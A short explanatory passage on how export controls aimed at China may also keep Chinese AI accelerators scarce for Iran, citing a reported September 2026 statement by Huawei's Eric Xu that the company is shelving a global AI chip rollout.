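Controls aimed at China may also affect Iran by keeping Chinese accelerators scarce. In September 2026 Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said the company could not meet demand even in China and had no plans for a full expansion abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. He said Huawei supplied limited quantities to some countries with particularly strong demand, but did not name them.
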